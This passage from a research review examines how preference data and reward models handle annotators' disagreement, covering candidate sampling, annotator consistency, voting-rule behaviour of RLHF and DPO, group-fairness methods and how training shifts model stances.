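The models can write traditional answers if told to, but they rarely do so by default. Zhang and colleagues therefore propose negatively correlated sampling, which generates the candidates together so that including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely. In their version, the model receives the user's prompt with an instruction to write four responses "that represent diverse values". It writes them one after another in a single output, so it can take account of the earlier answers when it writes the later ones. Software then splits the output at the marker that starts each response, and the annotator sees four separate candidates.

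One of their examples starts with the message "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When GPT-4o answered it four separate times, every reply began "Of course!" and most asked what was on the user's mind. When it wrote four replies together, one suggested that chatting might be another way to delay, while another defended a slow conversation as valuable in itself. A person who values hard work and a person who values company could disagree about which of these two replies is better.

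With this method, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The instruction did not name any of these values, and sets remained at least as likely to include secular-rational or self-expression answers. Community Alignment uses the method throughout. Annotators saw three answers generated this way and one default answer for the opening message, and four generated this way for later messages.

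The researchers then tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn. They made three datasets from PRISM's prompts. One had four separately generated answers from Llama 3.3 70B, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. In place of human annotators, GPT-4o picked the answer that best expressed a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained models on these choices in several ways and had GPT-4o compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. The table gives the trained model's win rate after SFT and DPO for the larger of the two models they tested. A rate of 50% means training made no difference.

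| Value the judge favoured | Separate answers, one model | Separate answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

The row for traditional values is the most striking. The judge always chose the more traditional answer, which no real panel would do, yet training on ordinary candidate answers barely changed the model. Using answers from 21 different models barely helped, because those models tend to answer in the same ways.

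The researchers' claim that existing methods fail to learn these preferences is slightly too strong, because training towards survival values with the answers from 21 models reached win rates of 60 to 65%. The new method also didn't always do better. When the researchers showed the smaller model ten examples instead of training it, negatively correlated examples did worse for survival values than PRISM's original answers, at 43% against 49%. But the overall pattern is clear, and it holds for both models and all three kinds of training they tried.

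In this experiment, the same model labeled the preferences and judged the results. Its labels matched the researchers' own 86% of the time on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. Using one model for both tasks is reasonable for testing whether training can pick up a preference from a given set of candidates, but it doesn't show whether people with traditional values would like the results. The model's idea of a traditional answer could be a caricature. For example, a devout mourner might prefer no blessing to a generic one.

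The evidence also covers only two scales, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it supports their remedy less strongly than their claim that a problem exists. Two well-known differences in values are enough to show that ordinary candidates miss something, but the researchers would need to test many more to show that the new candidates capture human disagreement in general. Even on the traditional scale, 40% of the new sets still had no traditional answer.

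### Whether a vote records a preference

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences and that their votes express them. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before considering how to combine the votes. The researchers sort responses into four kinds. A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no view but has to respond. A **constructed preference** is formed on the spot, from whatever the question brings to mind. A **measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the process, such as an annotator misreading the task. A **genuine preference** reflects something the person actually values, although it may still be unsettled.

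The idea of non-attitudes comes from research on public opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Choosing between two condolence messages is more concrete than taking a position on economic policy, and Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They are more doubtful that judgments of harm, neutrality or emotional support are stable.

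Ghafouri and colleagues searched two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for people who contradicted themselves. In *PluriHarms*, annotators based in the United States rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% of those in *PluriHarms* were inconsistent.

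The PRISM figure is hard to interpret because people may have good reasons to score different answers differently. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers. The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56% of pairs. That median seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs in the appendix, where the overall rate is 55%.

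The clearest evidence comes from 44 cases in which someone rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same model more than once. The scores differed by 35 points on average. One person scored a polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and 54. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as genuine but unsettled.

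These cases give little support to the paper's claim that such failures are common for the value judgments that matter most to alignment. Only four of the 44 were about value-laden subjects, and the researchers classified none of those as non-attitudes. Most of the non-attitudes were about greetings and other pleasantries, partly because the researchers used that label where they could not imagine a plausible preference. They also examined only inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases can't show how common inconsistency is.

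Inconsistent scores do not necessarily mean inconsistent choices. Kirk and colleagues warned that their slider would add noise. Someone who scores generously one day and strictly the next may give the same reply very different scores but still prefer it to the same alternative both times. Most preference data consist of choices between answers, and neither dataset includes a test of whether people repeat those choices.

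Inconsistent ratings matter more for representation if they don't cancel out across people. *PluriHarms* has examples of both outcomes among three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent in everything but wording. In one pair, about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, yet the averages were 48 and 49. In another, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 80 and 65. A bigger panel would help average out inconsistencies like those in the first pair, but it wouldn't remove the gap in the second, because the wording shifted many people's scores in the same direction. With only three pairs, and one researcher deciding what counted as equivalent, the data can't show which outcome is more typical.

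According to the paper's abstract, removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by over 13 points. Both figures look too high. The 13-point shift is the gap between the more consistent and less consistent halves of annotators, so dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. To test the verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five. The majority changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine both counts, in which case removing the inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts.

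The consistency measure compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts. A person who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme will therefore look less consistent than one who condemns them all. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators rated prompts as more harmful. Demographic traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer who filtered annotators by this measure could get stricter verdicts from a panel that looked just as demographically representative.

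Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested stability differently, by secretly swapping people's choices between texts. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, which suggests many of their preferences were weak, though some may not have remembered which text they had picked. Wu also tested fifteen models as judges and found that they detected swaps by superficially matching text, so replacing people with models does not obviously help.

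None of this makes it pointless to ask who the annotators are, but it does change what a representative sample can deliver. Suppose a share s of votes are coin flips. If a proportion p of a group truly prefers an answer, the data will show

(1 − s) · p + s / 2

Random voting makes groups look more alike than they are. In the grief example, 90% of secular users and 30% of religious users preferred the secular reply. If a fifth of each group's votes were cast at random, the recorded shares would be 82% and 34%, and the difference between the groups would shrink from 60 points to 48.

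Asking people to judge answers they have no views on does more damage when another group does have views. For example, a representative panel, half of it religious, might compare two wordings of a funeral prayer. If 90% of the religious members prefer the same wording and the secular members pick at random, that wording gets only 70% of the overall vote, because the secular half's votes carry no information.

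Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of the items for each annotator, which they estimate would add 5 to 10% to the cost. Repeats would help identify votes that are close to random, but not annotators who consistently understand the question differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass this test. If that reading is more common in one country than in another, the data will show different preferences in the two countries even if their people want the same things from an assistant.

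## How one reward model handles people who disagree

Even if the annotators are the right people, have real preferences, and are choosing between responses that differ in ways they care about, the developer still has to fit a single reward model to their votes. That model gives each response one score for everybody.

### A weighted average of the groups

Take two groups of annotators and two answers, a and b. People in group A pick a 90% of the time, and people in group B pick it 10% of the time. If group A supplies a share w of the comparisons, the proportion of all votes that go to a is

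0.9 · w + 0.1 · (1 − w)

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives the same result for any number of groups: the reward model learns the average of their preferences, weighted by how much of the feedback each group supplied. Those weights depend on recruitment, so they match the groups' shares of the target population only by the developer's design or by chance.

When group A supplies 70% of the data, a gets 66% of the votes, and the best-fitting gap between the scores is ln(0.66/0.34), or about 0.66. If group A supplies 40% instead and everyone's preferences stay the same, a gets 42% of the votes and b gets the higher score.

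The ideal solution described earlier multiplies the SFT model's odds of giving one answer over another by e^(gap/β), where β sets how strongly the model is penalized for diverging from the SFT model. The table shows the results if the SFT model was equally likely to give either answer.

| Group A's share of the data | Votes for a | Score gap (a minus b) | Odds with β = 1 | Odds with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
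| 70% | 66% | 0.66 | 1.9 to 1 for a | 760 to 1 for a |
| 55% | 54% | 0.16 | 1.2 to 1 for a | 5 to 1 for a |
| 45% | 46% | −0.16 | 1.2 to 1 for b | 5 to 1 for b |
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 1.4 to 1 for b | 25 to 1 for b |

With β = 0.1, the model almost always gives the answer that a modest majority prefers, and a group that supplied 30% of the feedback gets its preferred answer about once in 761 replies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that strong optimization can magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. Researchers have to measure the effect in trained models separately.

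The pooled figure also hides what kind of disagreement there is. If everyone mildly favoured a and picked it 66% of the time, the reward model would receive the same votes as it does from two firmly opposed groups. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority verdict. This discards both the 66% figure and group B's votes before training starts, and the reward model then ranks answers by how many head-to-head majorities they win, which is known as Copeland's rule.

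### Hidden context

Group membership affects annotators' votes, but the reward model never receives it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that influences people's choices but is not part of the model's input, such as an annotator's income, mood or instructions.

In one hypothetical example, a chatbot advises American high school students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That is slightly better for most users and much worse for students who need the grant to afford college.

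Siththaranjan and colleagues also measured the effect of hidden context in Anthropic's HH dataset. Annotators had to pick the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others, but the reward model's training data doesn't show which instruction applied. The researchers trained one reward model on each part of the dataset and one on both, and tested them on jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The combined model had learned a compromise between the two instructions that no annotator had applied. It scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25% of the jailbreak prompts, compared with 52% for the helpfulness model and 4% for the harmlessness model. It was much better than the harmlessness model at recognizing helpful answers to ordinary prompts, with 68% accuracy against 50%, which is chance.

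A developer can detect this kind of conflict without knowing who voted. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined. In another version, marking down answers with a wide range cut the jailbreak figure from 32% to 13% without making the model worse at judging helpfulness. A wide range shows that people disagree about an answer, but not who those people are.

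### Borda count

With more than two answers, a single reward model behaves like the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their Borda counts, where an answer's count is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The reason is simple. If the model predicts that an answer will win less often than it does, raising the answer's score improves the fit. At the best fit, the predicted and actual win rates therefore match for every answer y:

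Borda(y) = average over alternatives z of σ(r(y) − r(z))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count means a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models are trained on limited data and use one set of parameters for all prompts, so their scores match the Borda ranking only roughly.

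Borda count rewards answers that many people find acceptable, which can be a good way to settle a disagreement. It can also favour answers that hardly anyone likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO follows the same rule and gives an example about summaries. One third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preference. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones, but medium ones have the highest Borda count.

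Medium summaries win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, but this small lead has a much larger effect on the model. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1 and an SFT model that writes all three lengths equally often, a model trained on the votes would write medium summaries 36% of the time, compared with less than 2% if it maximized average value under the same penalty.

Borda count also depends on which alternatives the developer shows. In another example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better, and the data contain a third answer. Raising the third answer's share of the candidates from 2% to 4% reverses the ranking of the first two, even with unlimited data, because one of them beats the third answer more often than the other does. Near-duplicates can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues point out that if a model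 keeps rewording one answer, the number of versions can change the scores of everything compared with it. So the candidate responses affect how the reward model adds up annotators' preferences, as well as limiting which preferences annotators can express.

Real opinions can produce these reversals too. Shirali and colleagues reanalysed a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle the next time they bought a car. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average value, and the Borda winner changed when the options were used as alternatives at moderately different rates. The researchers picked this question as an illustration, and people don't need a common answer to it, but they found similar discrepancies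 in other Pew surveys.

### Whether strong preferences survive

People who care strongly about an answer get no more votes than people who barely care. Suppose 60% of users gain 1 from answer a and nothing from answer b, while 40% gain 5 from b and nothing from a. The average gain is 0.6 for a and 2 for b, but if everyone always votes for the answer they prefer, answer a wins with 60% of the votes.

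Noise can rescue the minority. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, those who gain 1 from a pick it only 73% of the time, while those who gain 5 from b pick b 99% of the time. The vote for a is then

0.6 · σ(1) + 0.4 · σ(−5) ≈ 0.44

so b wins. People with weak preferences partly cancel one another out, which leaves more influence to those who care.

This works only while the majority is unsure. If its members gain 3 from a and the minority gains 10 from b, nearly everyone votes the same way each time and a wins with 57% of the vote, although b's average gain is more than twice as high. People who already choose b every time can't give it more votes by caring about it more.

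In the Pell Grant case, Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that people always choose what they prefer, so the well-off majority wins however little it cares. With Bradley–Terry noise, the majority could lose. If 80% of users gained 0.1 from leaving the grant out and 20% gained 5 from including it, only 42% of votes would favour leaving it out. This depends on whether people really are less consistent about things that matter less to them. A well-off student might find a paragraph about grants only slightly annoying and still vote against it every time, in which case the noise would carry no information about how much people care.

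Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model ranks answers by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer, except for some unusual distributions. This condition fails when one answer divides people more than another. For example, a prayer in a condolence message probably divides people far more than advice to get some sleep.

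A better algorithm cannot fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that produces a definite ranking from comparisons alone can always order answers by their average value across people, even with unlimited data. Their proof covers people who always choose the answer they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to people whose probability of choosing an answer changes smoothly with how strongly they prefer it. This extension requires at least two answers, at least two types of user, and data with no information about who voted.

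### How much average usefulness is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. They define a training method's distortion as the best possible model's average value to users divided by the average value of the model the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, while a distortion of 2 means that, for some population, users could have had a model twice as good on average.

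The analysis assumes that each user assigns every answer a value u between 0 and 1, and picks answer a over answer b with probability σ(c · (u(a) − u(b))), where c measures how consistently people choose. (The paper calls this number β, but it is unrelated to the penalty weight.) The comparisons come from an unlimited number of independently drawn users. Both answers in a pair are drawn independently from one fixed distribution that covers every candidate. The analysis concerns a single prompt and lets the model assign any probabilities to its answers.

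If each user supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(c / 2) · (1 + e^(−c)) / (1 − e^(−c))

This is 1.08 for c = 1, about 2.5 for c = 5 and about 5 for c = 10. At c = 5, someone choosing between a perfect answer and a worthless one picks the perfect one 99.3% of the time.

The proof uses a population whose votes don't reveal its best answer. With c = 5, for example, suppose 20% of users value one special answer at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value the special answer at 0 and everything else at 0.1. Every comparison then splits almost exactly 50–50, because the minority's consistent votes for the special answer balance the majority's less consistent votes against it. The special answer's average value is 0.2 and every other answer's is 0.08, but the votes don't show which answer is special.

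RLHF's guarantee is weaker than this limit. When nothing keeps the trained model close to the SFT model, it gives the answer with the highest Borda count. RLHF's distortion is then at most the square of the expression above, or 6.4 for c = 5. For large c, the distortion can be at least about c, which is twice the theoretical limit. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

When there is a limit on how far the model may move from the SFT model, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with c. Gölz and colleagues prove this with three answers: a favourite, an acceptable answer and a niche answer. Suppose c = 5 and 97% of users value these at 1, 0.2 and 0 respectively, while the other 3% value only the niche answer, at 1. The SFT model almost never gives the favourite, but the favourite appears in the comparison data 200 times as often as either of the others.

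The scores of the other two answers therefore depend almost entirely on how often each beats the favourite. The acceptable answer beats it 3.2% of the time and the niche answer 3.6%, because of the loyal 3%, so the niche answer scores higher. The trained model can't move far enough to give the favourite often, but it can shift freely between the other two, so it ends up giving the niche answer. Users would have been more than six times better off on average with the acceptable one. A single reward model therefore does not always favour the larger group.

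In a direct contest, the acceptable answer beats the niche one 71% of the time. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, uses such results without fitting scores. It looks for a model whose answers would not lose on average to those of any other permitted model. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, whichever pairs the developer collects and however tight the limit on permitted models.

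In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, defend RLHF. They trace the exponential loss to the mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the SFT model gives. They study a version of RLHF that caps the fitted scores before reinforcement learning. In a representative setting, its distortion is roughly proportional to c · B, where B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, the distortion is proportional to c, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) state the conditions for this matched case: c is at least 1, the comparisons are unlimited, and both answers in each pair are drawn independently from the SFT model.

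The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that RLHF does not usually break down just because users have diverse preferences. For average usefulness, this conclusion is more persuasive than the exponential result, because developers usually generate candidate answers with the model in training or a closely related one. Some mismatch between the answers and the model is still common, as when Meta reused HH, which contains another company's answers, for Llama 2. Negatively correlated sampling also creates a mismatch, because it produces answers that the model rarely writes. If it raised the share of traditional answers from 4% to 15%, the mismatch would be mild, since the logarithm of that ratio is 1.3. But the method also makes the answers in a set depend on one another, and the guarantee for RLHF assumes that they are independent.

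### When the average hides a group

A model can be nearly ideal on average and still fail a particular group. If group A in the first example makes up 70% of users as well as 70% of the data, and both groups care equally, the best single policy for average value is to always give answer a. The ideal model with β = 0.1 almost does that, so its distortion is close to 1, but group B almost never gets the answer it wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) therefore examines how these losses arise for individual participants and groups.

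Brodkey and colleagues found this pattern in people's taste in coffee, where learning from everyone's votes raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. They took ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people, simulated one comparison per person, and learned how often to serve each coffee. They then compared the result with the best single policy for each of six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and expertise. Nash learning, which served everyone the same mix, had a distortion of 1.28 for the worst-off group. Serving the coffees at random did better, at 1.12.

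Brodkey and colleagues reduced the figure to 1.08 with a method that gives different groups different mixes. They chose some of the groups for their unusual tastes, so the improvement may be smaller for other groupings. The method also requires information about which groups a user belongs to, both during training and when it answers.

If everyone must get the same model, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable for a group with distinctive preferences. They assume unlimited data and a reward that is a weighted sum of an answer's features. The difference between the weights fitted to everyone and the weights that suit group u is then at least

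ε · (1 − η) / (4D)

where η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how much its preferences stand out from those of the other groups, and D is the maximum size of the features. They derive a similar lower bound for the trained model's loss, which also grows with ε and shrinks as η rises.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it is hardly surprising that one set of scores cannot suit two groups that disagree. The bound also shows how the loss depends on a group's share of the data, though it is a poor estimate of the loss's size. In the first example, the lower bound on the difference for group B is 0.14/D, but the actual difference is at least ten times as large.

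Their experiment with film reviews is more worrying, because the two groups' preferences were compatible. The majority preferred positive reviews and barely cared about length, while the minority preferred concise reviews and barely cared about tone. A short, positive review would have pleased both, but the model trained with a single reward wrote very positive reviews without making them concise.

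Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into groups according to their choices and fits a separate reward model to each. It then trains one language model to make the worst-off group as well off as possible, by maximizing

the minimum over groups u of the average of [ r_u(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) ]

where r_u is group u's reward model and the other symbols have the same meaning as in ordinary RLHF.

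Protecting the worst-off group can leave everyone else much worse off. In the earlier example, 60% of people gain 1 from a and 40% gain 5 from b. Without the penalty, MaxMin-RLHF gives a five times in six, so each group gains an average of 0.83. Always giving b would raise the average across everyone to 2, but the majority would gain nothing.

Shirali and colleagues raise a more basic objection. Votes show only the gaps between a group's scores, so adding a point to all of one group's scores fits its votes equally well but changes which group counts as worst off. If the 40% group's scores all rise by one point, MaxMin-RLHF gives *a* every time instead of five times in six. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards gives the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the votes. A developer who wants to protect the worst-off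 group therefore has to decide how to compare gains between groups, because the votes don't determine this.

MaxMin-RLHF also needs enough data from the group it is supposed to protect. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) repeated the film review experiment with minorities that supplied 1% to 20% of the data. The reviews suited smaller minorities less well, and they suited the minority nearly as well as the majority only when it supplied about 20% of the data. The error of a reward model fitted to one group shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. If a group supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, its error bound is about ten times as large as one based on the whole dataset.

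SharedRep-RLHF uses everyone's data to learn a set of common traits, such as conciseness or politeness, and then estimates how much weight each group gives to each trait. A small group needs to supply only enough data to estimate its weights. The method raised win rates by up to 20% compared with MaxMin-RLHF in tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue.

The mathematical guarantees assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that each group's preferences are a mixture of the common traits, and that every annotator's group is known (although software can estimate the groups). Mukherjee and colleagues' error bound for each group depends on the size of the whole dataset, not on how much data the group supplied. The bound can't be right for a group with only a handful of comparisons, because other people's votes don't reveal how that group weighs the traits. The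 method should work best for small groups that care about the same things as everyone else but in different proportions. If only devout users care about the wording of a prayer, the model has to learn that trait from their few comparisons, and it can't learn the trait if they supplied none.

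## How much preference data shapes a trained model's values

An assistant that favours some people's views over others' may have picked up that skew before preference training, from its pretraining text or from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In that case, recruiting a perfectly representative panel of annotators might change little.

Four experiments help to separate these causes. The researchers measured "values" narrowly, as the words a reward model scored highest, how toxic or emotionally aware a model's answers were, or the positions its answers took on subjects such as immigration.

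### When the training data lean one way

The most direct test is to change the mix of opinions in the data and see how the model changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, using multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. They chose questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale: 200 that divided Democrats from Republicans, 156 that divided college graduates from people with a high school education or less, and 104 that divided evangelical Protestants from everyone else.

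For each pair of groups, the researchers built 11 training sets, in which the share of examples with the first group's answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. The sets covered half of the questions, each reworded in 25 ways. The researchers kept the other half to test whether a lean would spread to questions the model had not seen.

They then trained three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters each (versions of Llama, Qwen and OLMo). Every run began with SFT. Some ended there, and others continued with DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes a group of answers to a prompt and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The last stage used the skewed data, and any earlier stages used an even mix.

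The researchers measured each model's lean with an agreement score,

A(p) = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where p is the first group's share of the training examples, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and second group's usual answer. The amplification score is A(p) − p when p is above 0.5, and p − A(p) when p is below 0.5. For example, if 70% of the examples gave Democratic answers and the model sided with Democrats on 82% of the questions, the amplification score would be 12 points.

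On the questions that training covered, amplification averaged between 5.5 and 14.2 points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. A model that always sided with the larger group would average 25 points, so the measured amplification was between about a fifth and just over half of the maximum possible.

On the other questions, the average was negative in all but one case, which means the models leaned less than the data did, but they still leaned. Averaged over the 11 mixtures, the training data were 27 points away from an even split. The models were 30 to 37 points away on covered questions and 9 to 26 points away on the rest. A skew in the data on some subjects can therefore affect answers on others, though more weakly.

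Amplification persisted when the researchers used each model's full answer probabilities, and also when they mixed general task data into the training sets. Some of the amplification they first measured could still be an artefact of the scoring, because they had recorded only each model's most probable answer. Under that method, a model that had learned a 70–30 split perfectly would give the more common answer every time.

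Amplification shrank when the models learned to write out their reasoning before answering, and their agreement with each group then roughly matched the group's share of the data. This is an improvement only if those shares were right. If a group makes up half of the population but only 30% of the data, the model would still agree with it only about 30% of the time.

The experiment's data contrasted opinions much more sharply than ordinary preference data do, so skew in the data had an unusually good chance of influencing the model. Every opinion example favored one side, and every DPO pair contrasted one group's answer with the other's. The researchers also represented each group by its most common answer, even though the two groups' answers were distributed similarly on many questions.

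### Pairs that do not disagree about values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found in *Value Drifts* that ordinary preference data changed models' stances far less. They took 550 questions on 11 contested topics from PRISM and had each model answer every question five times at many points during training. They used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral on the topic, then measured how much the average probability of each stance changed between the start and end of a training stage.

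They used about 61,000 pairs from each of two popular preference datasets. People labelled Anthropic's HH, while UltraFeedback consists of AI feedback. They trained models on each dataset with DPO, its relative SimPO, and PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that many developers use for RLHF. They report that in all cases the models largely kept the stances they had after SFT.

Their phrase "minimal to no value drift" is too strong. On UltraFeedback, support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 points with SimPO. DPO moved no stance by more than 13 points on the three topics with reported figures. There is also less evidence on human feedback. For HH, the researchers plot the results for abortion and say the other topics look similar, but their table of changes covers only UltraFeedback.

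The researchers suspected the data rather than the training methods, so they compared the stances of the chosen and rejected answers. In most pairs in both datasets, the answers took nearly the same stance and differed mainly in length, tone or writing style. A vote between two such answers contains almost no information about whether the annotator supports immigration.

To test this explanation, they built a dataset with much more contrast. For each of 9,453 prompts, a Qwen model wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. One version always marked the supporting answer as preferred, and the other always marked the opposing answer. The table shows how many percentage points the probability of the preferred stance moved for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

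| Topic and winning stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, support | −1 | +84 | +43 |
| Abortion, oppose | +1 | +90 | 0 |
| Immigration, support | 0 | +53 | +15 |
| Immigration, oppose | +8 | +46 | +2 |

With DPO, this dataset moved the model's stances several times as far as UltraFeedback did, although it had less than a sixth as many pairs. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances a great deal when the two responses in a pair take different stances.

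The differences between the columns are harder to interpret. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model. But they also ran DPO at 20 times the learning rate they used for PPO and SimPO, so it took larger steps. And in their appendix, PPO moved some stances by 30 to 50 points after SFT on a different dataset. That result is uncertain too, because the appendix lists identical changes for a Llama model and a Qwen model, so at least one set must be a mistake.

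Zhang and colleagues found that training on ordinary candidate responses barely moved a model towards traditional values, which is consistent with the importance of contrast. Contrast also changes the explanation for the grief example. If the SFT model rarely writes a prayer, annotators will rarely have the chance to choose one, and the finished model will rarely offer one, whoever the annotators are. Someone who surveyed the annotators and found that nearly all were secular might wrongly conclude that this was the cause.

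People want more from an assistant than particular stances, though. Pairs of responses that differ in length, tone and style can teach a model which to prefer, and people disagree about those qualities too. Siththaranjan and colleagues' separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness showed that preference data also affect caution. A skewed panel may therefore have more influence over how warm, blunt or cautious an assistant is than over its position on abortion.

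### What the model brings to preference training

If ordinary preference data mostly don't change a model's stances, the stances must come from earlier in training. Bhatia and colleagues compared SFT on WildChat, a public dataset of real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with SFT on Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers written by an earlier OpenAI model. SFT on WildChat raised the Llama model's probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

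The datasets had the same leanings. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. Of the 500 neutral WildChat examples the researchers examined, 62% were refusals and 38% discussed the subject in a balanced way. Much of what the model learned as neutrality was GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with human feedback, so some annotators' preferences may have reached the new models through it.

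Bhatia and colleagues also point to a 2026 analysis of Google's Gemini by Josh Engels and others, which suggests that SFT has a similar influence on safety behaviour. This is useful support because the largest models in the Bhatia study had only 8 billion parameters.

The training method affects how easily a developer can remove a model's existing lean. Liu and colleagues made 11 versions of a Llama model whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0% to 99%, then trained each version further on new mixtures of opinions. With a second round of SFT, every version reached an even balance when between 40% and 60% of the new examples gave Democratic answers. With DPO, a balanced dataset left each version close to where it had started, and the most extreme versions needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to reach balance. With GRPO, some versions did not reach balance with any mixture.

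The formula for DPO explains why balanced data can fail. SFT fits the model's answers directly to the examples, so a 50–50 dataset pulls the answers towards 50–50. DPO fits the votes to the *change* from the starting model. If the votes are evenly split, the best-fitting change is zero, and the original lean survives. Suppose a model starts with odds of k to 1 in favour of Republican answers. In the ideal solution, the share of pairs that must favour the Democratic answer to bring the model to an even balance is

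k^β / (1 + k^β)

where β is the penalty weight from before. With β = 0.1, the value that Liu and colleagues used, a model with odds of 99 to 1 needs 61% of the pairs to favour the Democratic answer, and one with odds of 10,000 to 1 needs 72%. A developer who carefully balances the annotators and then runs DPO on a lopsided model may therefore preserve the imbalance.

Some of what a model brings to preference training predates SFT. A reward model starts out as a language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, investigated how much of the original model's values it keeps. They had ten leading public reward models, some built on Google's Gemma 2 and others on Meta's Llama 3, score one-word answers to 54 versions of the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked about the worst thing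 instead. They sorted the answers using a word list from psychology that separates **agency**, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success, ability), from **communion**, which concerns relationships (love, family, friendship).

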